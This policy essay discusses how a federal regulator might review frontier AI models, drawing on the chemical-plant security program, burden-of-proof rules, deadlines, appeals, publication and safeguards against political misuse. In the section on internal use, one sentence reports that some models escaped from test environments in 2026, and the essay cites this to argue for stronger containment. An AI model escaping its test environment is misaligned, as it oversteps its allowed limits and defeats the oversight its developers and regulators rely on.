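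A drawback of random assignment is that each new evaluator must learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Appointing evaluators for two or three years would reduce this repeated work while still preventing a developer from replacing an evaluator that criticised it. Khan suggests that government could more simply assess the developers itself, since there are only about five at the frontier, and that it might do so faster and more independently than a private industry built from nothing.

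### Chemical plants and the cost of a slow regulator

The United States has already given an understaffed office the job of approving thousands of security plans. In 2006, Congress authorised the Department of Homeland Security to regulate chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. Under the resulting program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, each high-risk plant assessed its own weaknesses and wrote a security plan, which the department had to approve.

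Under the statute, officials could reject a plan that failed to meet the department's performance standards, but not "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure". An official could tell a plant that intruders would be able to reach its chlorine tanks but could not insist on a particular fence. If a plant did not comply, the department had to explain the deficiencies in writing and offer an "opportunity for consultation" before ordering it to comply. The department could eventually fine the plant or shut it down.

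This would be a sensible model for AI safeguards, which change too fast for a statute to prescribe, but the department could not review plans fast enough. It issued its main rules in 2007 and did not approve a plan until 2012. In April 2013, the Government Accountability Office reported that about 3,120 plans were waiting. The office estimated that clearing them would take seven to nine years at the department's expected pace of 30 to 40 a month, not counting inspections to check whether plants followed their approved plans. The plants kept operating while they waited, so the approval requirement had little practical effect on most of them.

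The department later simplified its reviews and cleared most of the backlog. In 2014, Congress also let lower-risk plants get faster approval by certifying that they had adopted the measures in official guidance. Only two of nearly 2,500 eligible plants had used this option by 2017, according to the Government Accountability Office. Plants apparently preferred a slower review of their own plans to faster approval based on preset measures.

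The program's temporary legal authority then expired on July 28, 2023, for reasons unrelated to its performance. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. After that, the department could no longer require plants to keep their security plans or to admit its inspectors.

An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read. If five developers each released four major models a year and a team needed two months for each, the work would take 40 team-months, or about four full-time teams. The agency could staff this if it can find the people before the duty begins. The 2023 lapse also suggests that if Congress permanently overrode state AI laws but gave the federal regulator only temporary powers, those powers could expire and leave nobody in charge. The override should end whenever the federal powers do.

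### Burden of proof and missed deadlines

Suppose Congress forbids the release of any model with more than a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. One team of experts estimates 1%, another estimates 3%, and neither can prove the other wrong. The developer could release the model if the government had to show that the risk was above the limit, but not if the developer had to show that it was below. Evidence about frontier AI is so poor that the outcome of many disputes would depend on who has the burden of proof.

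Britain's offshore law places the burden of proof on the operator, while Anthropic's draft places it on the Commerce Department. Before release, the developer is the better choice, because it holds most of the evidence and would otherwise gain from not investigating awkward questions. The case for putting the burden on government is stronger once hospitals and businesses depend on a model, since an unjustified suspension would then harm people who had no part in the dispute. Even then, officials should be able to order a short pause on weaker evidence.

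The law must also specify what has to be proved. Suppose a 45-day suspension costs $5 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The suspension is worth its cost if it removes more than a 0.5% chance of that catastrophe. But a judge who required proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not would let a model with a 40% chance of causing one stay on the market. The statute should instead have the judge decide whether the evidence shows that the risk exceeds the limit, and should let the judge consider the harm from inaction.

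A deadline missed by the agency can have an equally large effect. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models a month and developers submit ten on March 1, with a 30-day deadline. Under OpenAI's rule, the developers could release the other eight on March 31 without an evaluation. If the lack of a decision counted as a refusal, as in the offshore regime, the last two would wait until the end of July even if they were safe. As a compromise, a statute could allow release only to vetted users until the agency finished, with a firm limit on the extra time. The review period should start only when the developer has submitted complete evidence. Otherwise, the developer could use up the period by supplying evidence slowly.

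### Appeals, publication and internal use

A developer needs some way to challenge a mistaken refusal. In the TikTok case, the courts largely deferred to the government's judgment about security, whereas Anthropic's draft would give officials little or no deference. Congress could let a court examine for itself whether officials used the right criteria, disclosed their evidence and treated similar models alike, while giving some weight to their technical predictions. Congress would also have to decide whether a refusal stays in force during the appeal. If the refusal is suspended, a developer could release a dangerous model before the court rules. Keeping it in force would require a short deadline for the court, because a model can be out of date within months.

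Publication lets outsiders assess the agency's decisions. Anthropic's framework sets a useful standard: a reader of the public risk report should reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. OpenAI would let developers make "appropriate redactions" to their reports. Khan objects that this phrase could cover almost anything, and recommends that the regulator receive a full copy and that somebody be responsible for settling disputes over what to remove. The agency should also publish its reasons, particularly when it accepts a plan that its technical staff had criticised.

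Congress also has to choose the event that triggers a review. The mandatory evaluation OpenAI proposes would come before public release, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months without one. The blueprint would have outside assessors periodically examine highly capable internal deployments, but their findings would only inform policy. The Commons committee lists weak controls on internal use, training and containment among its ten gaps. These controls matter because models can escape from test environments, as some did in 2026. A better trigger would be when a developer first uses a model extensively in-house, or when it first gives the model access to tools that could reach outside systems.

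### Protection against political misuse

Any official who can stop a model can also threaten to stop it for the wrong reasons. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat. But a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit allowed the department to exclude Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider.

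Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a wider shift towards "ad hoc government control". On June 5, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how government uses their technology. A government may choose its own suppliers, and these contract decisions were not about catastrophic risk. But an administration in such a dispute could use a safety review to pressure the company, and a developer with a finished model awaiting approval would find that pressure hard to resist.

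Anthropic's framework proposes that the agency hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and that no developer gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities and test results. Written criteria and a quick appeal would help enforce this. Congress could also have career scientists publish their technical finding before a political appointee makes the decision, so anyone could see when the decision differed from the finding.

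These protections mostly help a company that officials treat too harshly, but an administration might also favour a developer and ignore a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft offers little protection against this, because only Commerce could ask the court to block a model, and the draft bars other officials and the states from doing so. Congress could require Commerce to respond publicly, within a fixed number of days, whenever an evaluator reports an imminent risk. If Commerce decided not to act, it would have to give reasons that a court or a congressional committee could examine.
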